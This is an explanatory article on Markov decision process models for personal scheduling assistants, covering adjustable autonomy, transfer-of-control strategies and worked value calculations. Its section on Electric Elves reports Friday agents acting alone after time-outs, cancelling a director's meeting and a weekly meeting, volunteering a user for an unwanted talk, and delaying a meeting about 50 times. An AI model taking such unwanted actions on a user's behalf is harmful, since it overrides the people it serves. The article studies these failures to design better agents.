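# Markov decision process models of personal assistants that schedule on a user's behalf

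## How does a Markov decision process describe a scheduling assistant?

A scheduling assistant is software that manages a person's appointments. It can move a meeting, cancel it, or tell the other attendees that someone is running late. Much of this work comes after a meeting is on the calendar, because people get held up, forget, or sit in another meeting that overruns. The assistant then has to decide what to do about the meeting that is about to start. It faces that decision again every few minutes, usually without knowing whether the user is on the way or will answer a message.

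The standard mathematical model for repeated choices of this sort is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and rewards. Richard Bellman introduced it in 1957, and it was developed mainly in operations research. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011), a survey first published in 1999, described how the model could be used in artificial intelligence, with the example of a robot that fetches an office worker's mail and coffee. Around the same time, a group at the University of Southern California applied it to real meetings in Electric Elves, a system of software assistants that ran in their research office from June 2000.

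### A meeting at 3 pm

Suppose a user may be late for a 3:00 meeting. A state describes the situation at one moment in enough detail to choose an action. Four items are enough here: the minutes left until the currently scheduled start, the user's location, the number of times the assistant has already delayed the meeting, and whether the user has answered a question about it. One state is "five minutes to go, user out of the building, no delays so far, no answer."

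With five-minute steps from an hour before the meeting's start to an hour after it, four possible locations, zero to three delays and a yes or no for the answer, there are 25 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 800 possible states. Each further item multiplies that number, so distinguishing five types of meeting would raise it to 4,000. Boutilier and colleagues name this growth as a main reason AI researchers doubted that MDPs could handle problems of realistic size.

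In each state the assistant picks one action. The usual repertoire comes from Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, an article on Electric Elves that first appeared in 2002:

| Action | What happens next | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | The clock moves on, and the user may move too | The others' time, once the start has passed |
| Ask the user | An answer arrives before the next step, or none does | An interruption |
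| Delay | The others get a later start, and the count of delays rises by one | Disruption to everyone's day |
| Cancel | The meeting does not take place | Whatever the meeting was worth |
| Announce attendance | The others expect the user | Wasted waiting, if the user never comes |
| Announce absence | The others start alone | The user's contribution |

The assistant chooses its action but has little control over what happens next, so the model includes transition probabilities, which give the chance of each possible next state for every state and action. When the assistant asks the user something, for example, the user may or may not reply, and Scerri and colleagues derive the chance of each outcome from how fast the user tends to reply. They put the average reply time at five minutes for a dialog box on the user's workstation and an hour for a message to a handheld computer. They also model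 a reply as equally likely in every minute that passes. Under that assumption, those averages work out to about a 63% chance of an answer within five minutes at the workstation and about 8% on the handheld.

The reward function assigns each outcome a number, called a reward, that represents how good the outcome is. The reward is positive when a meeting takes place with the user present, and negative when attendees are left waiting with nobody to start the discussion.

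Solving a Markov decision process produces a policy, a rule that gives the action to take in every state. *Electric Elves*, a 2002 account of the system by Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, describes part of one. If the user has not arrived five minutes before a meeting starts, the assistant asks what to do. If the user is still missing at the start, it waits, and five minutes later it delays the meeting by 15 minutes without asking again. Unlike an ordinary plan, a policy has an entry for every state, including ones the assistant will never reach. If the user walks in one minute before the start, the assistant looks up the action for the new state instead of planning again.

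### Why past delays belong in the state

The word "Markov" refers to a restriction on all this. Once the present state is fixed, anything that happened earlier must make no difference to the prediction of what comes next:

Pr(next state | present state, action, all earlier states and actions) = Pr(next state | present state, action)

Boutilier and colleagues point out that the Markov property, under which the next state depends only on the current state and action, belongs to the model and not to the system it describes. People in a real office, for example, remember who kept them waiting last week. If that history matters, the designer can include it in the state, and the property holds again. This works whenever the relevant history has a limited length, but it makes the set of states larger.

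The state should include, for example, how many times a meeting has been delayed, because that count affects both the probabilities and the rewards. Attendees who have already sat through two postponements may not turn up for the third. Scerri and colleagues also note that a third delay carries a much larger penalty than the first, because each delay annoys the other participants more than the last. Without the count, five minutes before the original start time is the same state as five minutes before a start time that has already been pushed back three times, and a policy can hold only one action for that state. If that action is "delay", the assistant will delay the meeting every time it reaches that state. No choice of reward can make one delay acceptable and four unacceptable, because the model gives each of those delays the same reward.

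The same test applies to anything else a designer might leave out of the state, such as how long ago the assistant asked. The designer can leave that time out if a reply is equally likely in every minute, but needs to include it if a user who has ignored a message for ten minutes will probably go on ignoring it.

### Working backwards

To find the best policy, the assistant needs to know how good it is to be in each state. The value of a state, V(s), is the total reward it can expect from there onwards if it always acts as well as possible. The Bellman equation ties the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

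V(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

R(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ comes next, and the sum runs over all possible next states. So for each action, add what it brings now to the average of what it leads to, then keep the best action. (For tasks that never end, such as keeping a laboratory tidy, designers usually multiply the second term by a discount factor a little below one, so that the total stays finite. A single meeting is over soon enough to do without.)

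The equation defines values in terms of later values, so when a problem has a last step, value iteration starts there. It computes the final values first, uses them to compute the values one step earlier, and repeats this until it reaches the first step. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this procedure backward induction.

Suppose it is 3:00 and the user has not answered. Delaying the meeting is worth 5 and starting without the user is worth 3, so the assistant would delay, and the state is worth 5.

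Now step back to 2:55. Delaying at once is again worth 5. Asking costs 1 for the interruption. With probability *p* it brings an answer worth 10, and otherwise the assistant ends up in the 3:00 state, worth 5. An answer is worth so much because the example takes it to be right, and Scerri and colleagues make the same assumption: a user who asks for 15 more minutes will be there in 15 minutes. If *p* is 0.6, asking is worth

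−1 + 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 7

which beats 5, so the assistant asks. If *p* is 0.1, asking is worth

−1 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5

and the assistant delays the meeting without asking anyone. These two probabilities are close to the 63% and 8% above. The same meeting at the same minute can therefore call for opposite actions, depending only on whether the user is at a desk or out with a handheld.

(Saying nothing until 3:00 is also worth 5 here, a tie with delaying at once. Any small charge for giving the others late notice breaks it in favour of delaying now.)

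Asking is better than delaying when *p*, the chance of an answer, exceeds the penalty for asking divided by the value an answer would add. Here that threshold is 1 / (10 − 5) = 0.2. More time helps only if the user is likely enough to reply. At 2:50, with *p* = 0.6 and another chance to ask later, asking is worth −1 + 6 + 0.4 × 7 = 7.8. With *p* = 0.1, delaying is still better even if the assistant starts earlier.

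By the same arithmetic, the best action also depends on how many times the meeting has been delayed, even when the user, the place and the minutes to go are the same. If the meeting has already been delayed three times and the model rules out a fourth delay, the best option when the start arrives without an answer is to begin without the user, which is worth 3. The break-even chance of an answer then falls to 1 / (10 − 3), or about 0.14. For a user who answers 16% of the time, asking is worth 4.8 against 5 for delaying while delays remain, so the assistant delays. Once the delays have run out, asking is worth 3.12 against 3 for waiting, so it asks.

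Keeping the count also makes the calculation easier. A 15-minute delay takes the assistant from five minutes before the start back to twenty minutes before it, so if the state recorded only the minutes, states could repeat and the calculation would have no last step to begin from. With the count in the state, no state repeats. For problems where states do repeat, value iteration begins with guesses and sweeps through all the states repeatedly until the values hardly change. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, describes that version and calls it quite inefficient, since each sweep goes through essentially the entire state space. With 800 states and six actions, a sweep takes at most 800 × 800 × 6 multiplications, just under four million, which a computer finishes almost instantly. Sweeps become slow when designers keep adding items to the state.

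### Deciding, and deciding who decides

The table above lists "ask the user" alongside "delay" and "cancel". This is how the model handles adjustable autonomy, an agent's ability to vary how much it decides itself and how much it hands to a person. *Adjustable Autonomy Challenges in Personal Assistant Agents* (Maheswaran, Tambe and colleagues, 2003) describes adjustable autonomy as selecting whether the agent, its user or another agent should make a decision when it arises. Handing a decision over is called a transfer of control. Nobody has to set a general level of independence for the assistant in advance, because the policy determines whether to transfer control in each state. In the example, that choice changed when *p* crossed 0.2.

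Chalupsky and colleagues observe that every decision the assistant makes alone saves the user some effort. But the assistant has only rough information about what the user is doing or wants, so it could order an expensive dinner for someone who is not hungry.

So far, the assistant has always been able to observe its current state. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the true state is hidden, and the agent acts on a belief, a probability distribution over the states it might be in.

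### Where the probabilities come from

The worked example was a planning problem, because the probabilities and rewards were given and only the calculation remained. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes planning, where the full model of the environment is an input, from reinforcement learning, where the agent starts out uncertain about the transitions and rewards and has to learn from what happens when it acts.

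This difference matters in practice for a scheduling assistant. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey of methods that combine the two, describes a model as reversible access to the process. With a model, the assistant can calculate what would happen if it chose "delay" at 2:55, then return to the same point and try "ask". In the office, it can't return to 2:55 after acting. If it cancels a meeting with an important visitor to learn what happens, it can't undo the cancellation once the visitor has gone home.

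A designer can estimate the probabilities from records of when a user arrived and replied, then plan as if the estimates were the true probabilities. Electric Elves worked partly this way. Chalupsky and colleagues report that their MDPs supported both planning ahead with a model and some learning of likelihoods, such as the chance that a user would reach a meeting on time. Rewards are harder to get from records, since a log of arrivals shows when people turned up but not how much they minded waiting.

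### Finding a free slot is a different problem

"Meeting scheduling" more often means finding a time when everyone is free. According to *Learning User Preferences and Understanding Calendar Contexts for Event Scheduling* (2018), work on events with several attendees concentrates on constraint satisfaction and often takes the users' preferences as known.

A scheduling problem typically consists of lists of meetings, people and time slots. *Compact SAT and MaxSAT Encodings for Business-to-Business Meeting Scheduling with Idle-Time Balancing* (2026) assigns meetings to slots so that no participant has two meetings at once and no slot has more meetings than there are locations. *I Want It That Way* (2023) schedules a single meeting and weights each constraint, so that "I need mornings" counts for more than "mornings if possible". Its solver picks the candidate time with the highest total weight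 of satisfied constraints, and can process 100,000 candidate times and 10,000 constraints in under ten seconds. Language models are now given the same kind of problem. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) includes a prompt with several people's free hours and a request for a 90-minute slot with ten-minute buffers, not before 10 am and as early in the week as possible.

These problems can be very hard to compute, but the calendars don't change while the solver works, no one fails to reply, and anyone can check the finished schedule against the constraints. The 3 pm meeting already has a time, but that schedule is failing because someone is late. The assistant now has to decide when to act, how much information to act on, and whom to inconvenience. If it decides to delay the meeting, it can use a constraint solver to find a new time that suits everybody, but the solver can't determine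 whether the assistant should ask the user first.

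## Why did rules learned from users fail at rescheduling meetings?

Researchers who built calendar assistants in the early 1990s had the software learn from what each user did, so that they wouldn't have to write down every user's preferences by hand. After enough examples, an assistant could predict how its user would treat a new meeting, and perhaps act on the prediction. The designers of Electric Elves started with the same approach but abandoned it after their agents cancelled meetings that should have gone ahead.

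### Assistants that learned by watching

*A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings* (Kozierok and Maes, 1992) described an agent that watched how its user handled meeting invitations. For each situation, the agent stored the user's action along with 32 features describing the meeting, any conflicting meetings and the user's schedule that day and week. When a new invitation arrived, the agent found the five most similar stored situations and predicted an action from what the user had done in them.

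It also calculated how confident it was:

confidence = (1 − (d₁ / n₁) / (d₂ / n₂)) × (n / 5)

Here d₁ is the distance to the most similar remembered case in which the user took the predicted action, and n₁ is the number of such cases among the five. d₂ and n₂ are the same quantities for cases in which the user did something else, and n is the number of cases similar enough to count. If the user accepted four of the five similar invitations, the nearest at distance 2, and declined one at distance 6, the agent predicts "accept" with a confidence of about 0.92. If the user accepted three, the nearest at distance 4, and declined two, the nearest at distance 5, confidence falls to about 0.47.

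The user set two cut-offs for this number. Above the lower one, the agent showed its prediction and could explain it by pointing to the past cases. Above the higher one, it could act without asking the user first and report afterwards. A cautious user could start by delegating nothing and hand over more as the predictions proved reliable.

The confidence number measures resemblance to past cases, not how much damage a wrong action would do. Kozierok and Maes suggested a further condition to limit the damage, under which the user might let the agent act alone only when the meeting was at least a certain time away. That presumably leaves time to correct a mistake, but it also means the agent can't act alone on a meeting that starts in five minutes.

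The agents were tested on simulated meeting requests and responses for a professor, her director and six students. Wrong predictions became much rarer as the agents gained experience, and the agents' confidence in them stayed low. But every invitation came with a response, so the test could not show what an agent should do when its user does not answer.

*Experience With a Learning Personal Assistant* (Mitchell, Caruana and colleagues, 1994) describes CAP, a Carnegie Mellon University project that a secretary had used since June 1991 to manage a faculty member's calendar. CAP learned to predict details such as a meeting's location, duration and day of the week. One of its methods was the decision tree, which reaches a prediction through a series of tests on a case's features. CAP gave its predictions as advice, so the secretary had to correct a wrong prediction, but the error did not by itself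 move anybody's meeting.

Neither assistant had to work quickly. Kozierok and Maes acknowledged that their method took more computing time per suggestion than a decision tree, but accepted this because scheduling decisions do not have to be made "right away".

### An office full of Fridays

Electric Elves had to make decisions that could not wait. Ten members of a research group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute used it heavily between June and December 2000. Each had a personal agent called Friday, and the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings in that time.

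Friday inferred its user's location from several sources. It read the calendar and checked for activity on the user's workstation, since a workstation that has been idle for a while suggests that the user is away. It could use infrared signals inside the building, and outside it used a GPS receiver attached to a Palm VII, a wireless handheld computer. Friday asked its user questions through a dialog box on the workstation or a message to the Palm or a mobile phone. When it rescheduled a meeting, it notified the other attendees' Fridays, which notified their users, so a mistaken cancellation reached everyone.

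Scerri and colleagues list four decisions in which Friday had to choose between acting and asking:

- **Attendance.** Would the user reach a meeting on time? This decision came up most often and was the hardest.
- **Closing an auction.** The group chose presenters for its research meetings by auction, with each Friday bidding on whether its user was able and willing to present. Waiting might bring in a better bid, but left the winner less time to prepare.
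- **Volunteering the user.** Should Friday offer its user for an open role, such as that presentation?
- **Lunch.** Should it order a meal, and which one? (The agents faxed orders to nearby restaurants. According to Chalupsky and colleagues, the owner of a local Subway remarked that he might have to think about marketing to computers.)

The user could usually answer these questions better than Friday could, but might be driving or in another meeting when the question arrived.

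### Two trees and a time-out

The first design took its inspiration from CAP. It used C4.5, a standard program for learning decision trees from examples.

During training, Friday recorded about a dozen attributes of each situation that required a decision. *Adaptive Agent Integration Architectures for Heterogeneous Team Members*, by Tambe, Pynadath and colleagues, mentions the meeting's time and place, the resources reserved for it, the number of attendees and the most important attendee. Friday then asked its user what it should do and whether the user would want it to make similar decisions alone in future.

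C4.5 learned two decision trees, one from each set of answers. The action tree predicted which action the user would choose. The asking tree determined whether Friday should act alone, and Friday consulted it first. If the result was yes, Friday took the action that the action tree predicted. Otherwise, it asked the user and waited for a reply.

Early results looked good. Tambe and colleagues took 58 real meetings from users' scheduling programs and made five random splits, each with 36 meetings for training and 22 for testing. They measured how often the software correctly predicted whether it should decide alone. Accuracy rose with the number of training examples, usually reaching 91%, or 20 of the 22 test meetings.

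That figure doesn't account for how serious each error was or whether anyone would answer the assistant's questions, and both mattered later. Wrongly deciding alone about an informal chat counts the same as wrongly deciding alone about a visit from the head of the division. Because the figure scores only the choice between asking and acting, correctly predicting that the assistant should ask counts as a success even if nobody would have answered.

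When the asking tree handed a decision to the user and the user did not respond, Friday waited indefinitely while the other attendees sat in the meeting room with no word from it. The designers added a time-out so that Friday carried out the action tree's recommendation if the user did not reply within five minutes.

The time-out improved performance, but after five minutes of silence it gave the action tree the very decisions that the asking tree had picked out as ones users wanted to make themselves. The action tree also had little relevant data for these cases, because it had learned from occasions when the user did answer. Someone who can't answer because they are stuck on a motorway may want something quite different from what they would want at a desk.

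### Four failures

The group then ran the system around the clock, and Scerri and colleagues report four of its dramatic failures. In one, the Friday assistant of Milind Tambe, who helped build the system, cancelled his meeting with the division director. They attribute this to over-generalisation, meaning that Friday had learned too broad a rule from its training examples.

Suppose a user has cancelled three meetings, each with one other person, and all the meetings that went ahead were larger. The single test "only one other attendee" separates the two groups perfectly, so C4.5 adds no other test to the decision tree. Even if the other person's rank is recorded, the tree won't use it unless the training examples show that it matters. The resulting rule cancels one-to-one meetings with students and with the director alike.

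Tambe's Friday also volunteered him for a presentation he was unwilling to give. Over-generalisation was again part of the cause, but so was the five-minute time-out. Friday had asked him first, but according to Chalupsky and colleagues, the time-out then obliged it to follow an incorrect rule. Scerri and colleagues report that users took roughly two days on average to decide about presenting. By the same arithmetic as for the workstation and the handheld, this gives about a 0.2% chance of a reply within five minutes, so Friday would have decided alone almost every time it asked.

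Another failure was attributed to the time-out alone. The Friday of David Pynadath, a colleague of Tambe's, had to act once the five minutes were up, and it wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. A short delay would have inconvenienced people far less and given Pynadath longer to reply. But the tree treated a delay as just another action it might recommend, so Friday could not choose one on the grounds that it was unsure and needed time.

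In the remaining failure, a Friday delayed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, for a total of about four hours. Scerri and colleagues say that it was applying its learned rule correctly. Each delay led back to the situation that had triggered the rule, as in a model that keeps no count of past delays. The failure did not come from a bad guess about the user.

Each time, Friday matched the present situation to an action without working out where that action would lead. An agent that looked ahead could have compared a string of short delays with one longer delay, or with cancelling. It would also have had to count the nuisance to the other attendees, which the rule left out.

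The four mistakes therefore needed different remedies. An agent that considered the harm a mistake could cause would have been less likely to cancel on the director. An agent that could delay a decision would not have had to cancel the weekly meeting or volunteer Tambe so soon. Planning ahead would have stopped the repeated delays. Learning the user's preferences more accurately would help with the over-generalised rules, but it would not by itself determine what Friday should do while waiting for an answer.

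### Could more examples have fixed it?

Scerri and colleagues concede that C4.5 might, in theory, have learned rules that balanced the costs, dealt with uncertainty and covered the special cases, but say that this would have taken a very large amount of training data.

An office like theirs may not have been able to supply enough examples. Over the seven months, some users had fewer than 20 meetings for Friday to monitor, compared with 36 examples in each training set of the early test. The most serious mistakes also involve unusual meetings, which appear least often in a user's records. Waiting several years for more examples creates another problem, because people change. Kozierok and Maes recommended limiting how many old cases an agent keeps, because the oldest may reflect habits its user no longer has.

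More examples of the same kind might not have been enough. Tambe and colleagues found that accuracy stopped improving beyond 36 examples. For meetings of "middle importance", users' answers about whether Friday should decide alone sometimes looked inconsistent. The users may have been inconsistent, or their answers may have depended on something the recorded attributes left out. In the second case, more examples would have repeated the same apparent contradiction. Learning when to stop delaying a meeting would also require a count of its past delays and examples of users refusing another one.

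Learned rules may still be useful for deciding when to ask. According to Scerri and colleagues, an agent needs to change its approach only when conditions such as the chance of a reply, or the harm done by keeping others waiting, vary widely from one decision to the next. When these conditions stay much the same, one approach may always be appropriate, and C4.5 might learn it from little data. An assistant that advises someone already working on the calendar, as CAP did, is probably closer to that case, because the person is there to accept or reject each suggestion.

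Friday's users moved around, and their meetings ranged from informal talks between colleagues to full lecture rooms, so a five-minute wait could be sensible for one decision but too risky for another. The group therefore replaced the decision trees with a Markov decision process, which could plan several steps ahead and weigh the harm of waiting against the harm of a mistake.

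## When should an assistant act alone, ask the user, or buy time with a delay?

To weigh the harm of waiting against the harm of a mistake, an assistant has to measure both on the same scale. Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, uses expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this idea to LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that helped people turn emails into calendar appointments.

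### LookOut's two thresholds

When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something because of it. It used a text classifier, first trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. LookOut then did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or filled in an appointment for the user to correct.

Each option has one utility if the user wants help and another if the user doesn't, on a scale from 0 to 1. If *p* is the probability that the user wants help, then

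EU(act) = *p* × u(act, help wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(act, help not wanted)

and the other two options have formulas of the same form. Suppose the utilities are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Option | Help wanted | Help not wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Act | 1 | 0 |

Doing nothing is best when *p* is below 0.29, asking is best between 0.29 and 0.75, and acting is best above 0.75. Asking would never be best if the assistant knew what the user wanted, because a user who wants an appointment would rather have it than answer a question about it. But a needless question is less annoying than a needless appointment, so asking is best when *p* is in the middle range.

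These thresholds depend on the circumstances. Horvitz notes that an unwanted appointment window does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting, and less harm on a large screen, which lowers it. He also measured how long people read a message before they wanted calendar help. This time increased with the length of the message, up to a point, so LookOut used the length to decide how long to wait before offering help.

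If the user ignored the question, LookOut's animated character waited a while, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. The higher *p* was, the longer it waited. Giving up like this is harmless when it affects only a user reading email, who can click on LookOut's icon later, but not when six people are waiting in a meeting room.

Scerri and colleagues object that LookOut does not address the possibility that a reply comes late or never. This is a little unfair because LookOut's character has a time-out, but the expected-utility calculation does not include it and gives a question the same value whether the answer takes five seconds or an hour.

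### A model with time in it

The model that Scerri and colleagues built for Electric Elves puts time into the calculation. It has four ingredients:

- EQ, the expected quality of a decision. This combines the chance that whoever decides will get it right with the harm done if they get it wrong. The user and the assistant each have their own EQ, and it can change over time.
- P, the probability distribution of the user's response time.
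- W, the wait cost, which is the total cost to the other participants of having no decision by time *t*. It never falls, and it stops growing at a deadline *L*, when delay has done all the harm it can do.
- D, a coordination change, such as delaying the meeting. It has a fixed cost *c* and a value *v*, the number of minutes by which it sets back the clock for wait costs.

An assistant combines these into a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of handing over a decision, taking it back and buying time. Scerri and colleagues write each strategy as a string of letters. *A* means the assistant decides, and *e* means it hands the decision to another entity, here always the user. A number in brackets is the time limit on the wait.

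| Strategy | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Decide alone at once |
| e | Ask the user and wait as long as it takes |
| eA | Ask, then decide alone if no answer comes in time |
| eDeA | Ask, delay the meeting, leave the question open, then decide alone |

In this notation, the decision-tree version of Friday at first followed *e* whenever it asked, and later e(5)A.

A decision that arrives at time *t* is worth its quality minus the wait cost up to then. To find the expected utility of a strategy, multiply that worth by the probability of a reply at each moment and add up over all moments, which means taking an integral. For the two simplest strategies this gives:

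EU(A) = EQ(A, 0) − W(0)

EU(e) = ∫(0 to L) P(t) × [EQ(e, t) − W(t)] dt + ∫(L to ∞) P(t) × [EQ(e, t) − W(L)] dt

The second integral covers replies that come after the deadline, when the wait cost has stopped growing. If the agent takes the decision back at time *T*, the first integral stops there, and a new term covers the case where the user has said nothing:

EU(eA) = ∫(0 to T) P(t) × [EQ(e, t) − W(t)] dt + Pr(no reply by T) × [EQ(A, T) − W(T)]

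A delay at time Δ changes what waiting costs from then on. The total cost by a later time *t* becomes

C(t) = W(Δ) + [W(t − v) − W(Δ − v)] + c

The first term is the cost of the waiting before the delay. The bracket is the cost of the waiting since then, charged at the rate that applied *v* minutes earlier. So if Friday delays a meeting by 15 minutes just as it is due to start, the next few minutes cost only what indecision costs a quarter of an hour before a meeting. The strategy as a whole is then worth

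EU(eDeA) = ∫(0 to Δ) P(t) × [EQ(e, t) − W(t)] dt + ∫(Δ to T) P(t) × [EQ(e, t) − C(t)] dt + Pr(no reply by T) × [EQ(A, T) − C(T)]

(Readers who consult the article will find a version in its running text with the signs inside the bracket reversed, which would reward the team for waiting. The article's full equation for eDeA has the signs used here.)

In the equations, a question's value comes only from its effect on the current decision. A question asked to learn the user's preferences for future decisions needs a different calculation.

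### Asking, acting and timing out

Suppose the user's decision about a meeting is worth 10 and the assistant's own is worth 4. Each minute the other attendees wait subtracts 0.5 from that value, and there is no deadline. As before, a user who hasn't replied yet is equally likely to reply in any given minute, so the reply time follows an exponential distribution.

Acting alone is worth 4. Asking and waiting is worth 10 minus half the average reply time in minutes. If the user takes five minutes on average, as Friday's users did at their workstations, asking is worth 7.5, so the assistant should ask. If the user takes 60 minutes, as they did on the handheld, asking is worth −20, so the assistant should decide alone even though its decision is much worse than the user's. The two options are equal at an average of 12 minutes.

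In this example, either waiting for a reply or deciding at once is always better than setting a time-out. With a limit of five minutes, eA is worth 6.21 for the user at the workstation, compared with 7.5 for simply waiting. For the user with the handheld, it is worth 2.08, compared with 4 for deciding at once. After five minutes of silence, the chance of a reply in the next minute and the value lost by waiting that minute are the same as they were at the start, so if waiting was right then, it is still right.

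This is a case of the first of three lemmas that Scerri and colleagues prove about strategies. Under this lemma, the agent should eventually take a decision back if, at some moment before the deadline, the expected cost of leaving it with the user exceeds the difference in quality between the user's decision and its own. If wait costs grow at a steady rate and the chance of a reply stays constant, no such moment arrives later, so an agent that was right to ask should wait indefinitely.

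The penalty for keeping people waiting in a meeting room probably doesn't grow steadily, though, because they will put up with two minutes more easily than twenty. Suppose the user replies in five minutes on average. Each minute of waiting then has roughly a one-in-five chance of bringing a reply that replaces a decision worth 4 with one worth 10, an expected gain of 1.2 a minute. If the penalty starts at 0.5 a minute and doubles every five minutes, it reaches 1.2 a minute after about 6.3 minutes, when the assistant should stop waiting and decide.

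So a time-out of about five minutes can be right. But if the assistant's own decision were worth only 1, the expected gain from waiting would be 1.8 a minute, and the right time-out would be a little over nine minutes.

### What a delay buys

In the next case, wait costs are again a steady 0.5 a minute, but the assistant can delay the meeting. The delay costs 2 and suspends the wait costs for 15 minutes. The assistant asks the user at the same time, and decides alone if no answer comes within the 15 minutes. The value of this plan is 10 times the chance of a reply within 15 minutes, plus 4 times the chance of no reply, minus 2.

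| Average reply time | Act alone | Ask and wait | Ask and delay, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 4 | 7.5 | 7.70 |
| 15 minutes | 4 | 2.5 | 5.79 |
| 60 minutes | 4 | −20 | 3.33 |

If the user takes five minutes on average to reply, a 15-minute delay improves on the best alternative by only 0.20, because the user would probably have answered soon anyway. If the average is 15 minutes, the delay adds 1.79, because the user is slow enough for waiting to do substantial harm but quick enough that an answer will probably come during the delay. If the average is 60 minutes, the delay makes things worse. The chance of a reply within 15 minutes is only 22%, so the assistant usually annoys everyone and then has to decide alone anyway.

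With these numbers, the delay is worthwhile when the user's average reply time is between about 4.4 and 37 minutes. It helps most at 12 minutes, where asking and acting alone are equally good.

Scerri and colleagues find the same hump when they assume that wait costs grow exponentially. In general, a delay belongs in a strategy if and only if it reduces the expected wait cost by more than the delay itself costs (their second lemma). Fewer situations meet that condition when wait costs grow more slowly.

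In the 15-minute case, if the first delay passes without an answer, the assistant can decide alone, which is worth 4, or delay again. A second delay with the same penalty is worth 5.79 from that point, so the assistant should take it, and the value of the whole plan rises to 6.45. The same reasoning applies to every later delay, so with a fixed penalty the assistant would keep delaying until the user answered. But if the second delay carries a penalty of 4 because the attendees are now irritated, it is worth only 3.79, and the assistant should decide alone after the first delay.

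By the third lemma, any number of delays can be optimal, given some combination of wait costs, response times and decision qualities. Further delays can stop being worthwhile because their cost rises or because an earlier delay has made them less useful. If wait costs are accelerating, the first delay returns them to an earlier stage, when they were growing slowly, so a second delay saves less. Together, the lemmas show that no single strategy is best in all situations and that a more elaborate strategy isn't always better than a simple one.

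### From the equations to an office

Scerri and colleagues put rough figures for their own office into the model. They used the average reply times given earlier and assumed that wait costs rose exponentially, faster for large meetings than for small ones. The user's decision could be about as good as Friday's or ten times better, depending on how important the meeting was. The cost of a delay also varied about tenfold from meeting to meeting. Some of the resulting utilities were:

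| Meeting and user's location | A | e | eA | eDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, active participant, in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, active participant, away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, passive participant, away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The enormous negative numbers come from the exponential wait cost. A user who is hard to reach will occasionally take many hours to reply, and the formula then gives a cost far larger than any delay in an office could cause. So the exact figures for *e* mean little, but their sign helps to explain why Friday's original strategy worked so badly. The model also explains the mixed record of e(5)A, which does well when the agent's decision is about as good as the user's and very badly when the user's is ten times better.

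In the first two rows, asking the user before deciding works much better than acting alone. In the last row it works no better, because the user is hard to reach and the meeting can go on without them.

Delaying adds only 0.15 to the value in the first row and lowers it in the other two, so it helps less than the invented example might suggest. But these figures are for a user who stays in one place. Real users return to their desks, which makes delaying more valuable, and the agents in daily use often delayed a meeting before asking anyone.

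To test whether longer strategies were useful outside their own office, Scerri and colleagues generated random teams of 3 to 25 possible decision makers, each with a random decision quality and average response time. One agent in every team could answer instantly but made worse decisions than anyone else. The penalty and value of a delay were also random, and the penalty for waiting rose exponentially at a rate that varied from team to team.

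In 70% of cases, the best strategy contained more than one transfer of control. When wait costs rose very slowly, it was usually best to hand the decision to the best decision maker and not transfer it again. When they rose fast, most of the best strategies gave the best decision maker a brief chance to decide, then had the instant agent decide. Longer strategies appeared at intermediate rates, though they usually had fewer than eight actions. The 70% depends on how the random numbers were drawn, so it shouldn't be read as the share of real decisions that need more than one transfer. It does show that the need for such strategies isn't limited to one office's meetings.

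Scerri and colleagues also compared the model with an experiment by Goodrich and colleagues, which measured how much a remotely operated robot's performance fell as its operator neglected it for longer. Performance fell less for robots with more autonomy, and the model produced curves of the same general shape. This is modest support for the model, because Scerri and colleagues already knew the results when they chose the decision qualities and wait costs for each type of robot control.

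The model is also limited because it treats each decision in isolation. Scerri and colleagues point out that a user who receives many questions at once is less likely to answer any of them promptly. If another attendee's assistant is about to delay the meeting anyway, the user's assistant may not need to interrupt the user.

### When the user and the assistant disagree

In all these calculations, the user's answer settles the matter. Schurr, Marecki and Tambe object in *RIAACT* (2008) that this treats human decisions as infallible. They studied disaster response, where a human commander directs a team of fire-engine agents. The commander sees the whole city but may not know what is happening at a particular fire, and in earlier simulations human advice had sometimes made the team perform worse.

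EQ already allows for mistakes, since a user who is often wrong has a lower expected quality, but it is an average over all the user's answers. It gives the assistant no way to respond to evidence against the answer it has just received, such as when a user says "I'll be there at 3:15" and the GPS receiver puts them 40 minutes away.

RIAACT (Resolving Inconsistencies with Adjustable Autonomy in Continuous Time) adds states that record whether the assistant and the user agree on a decision. After either one decides, the process moves to a "consistent" state if the other has no objection and to an "inconsistent" state otherwise. From an inconsistent state, the team can carry out the decision anyway or try to resolve the disagreement, which takes an uncertain amount of time. The model treats time as continuous because a planner with coarse time steps can miss the last moment at which resolving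 is still worth a try, and very fine steps create too many states to manage.

Schurr and colleagues worked out a policy for a team of six agents. If the human had control, the policy left the decision with the human until 3.6 seconds before the deadline, then gave it to the agents, who were faster but made worse decisions. If the agents had made a decision and the human disagreed, the policy was to try to resolve the disagreement only if at least 14.8 seconds remained. Resolving a disagreement took nine seconds on average.

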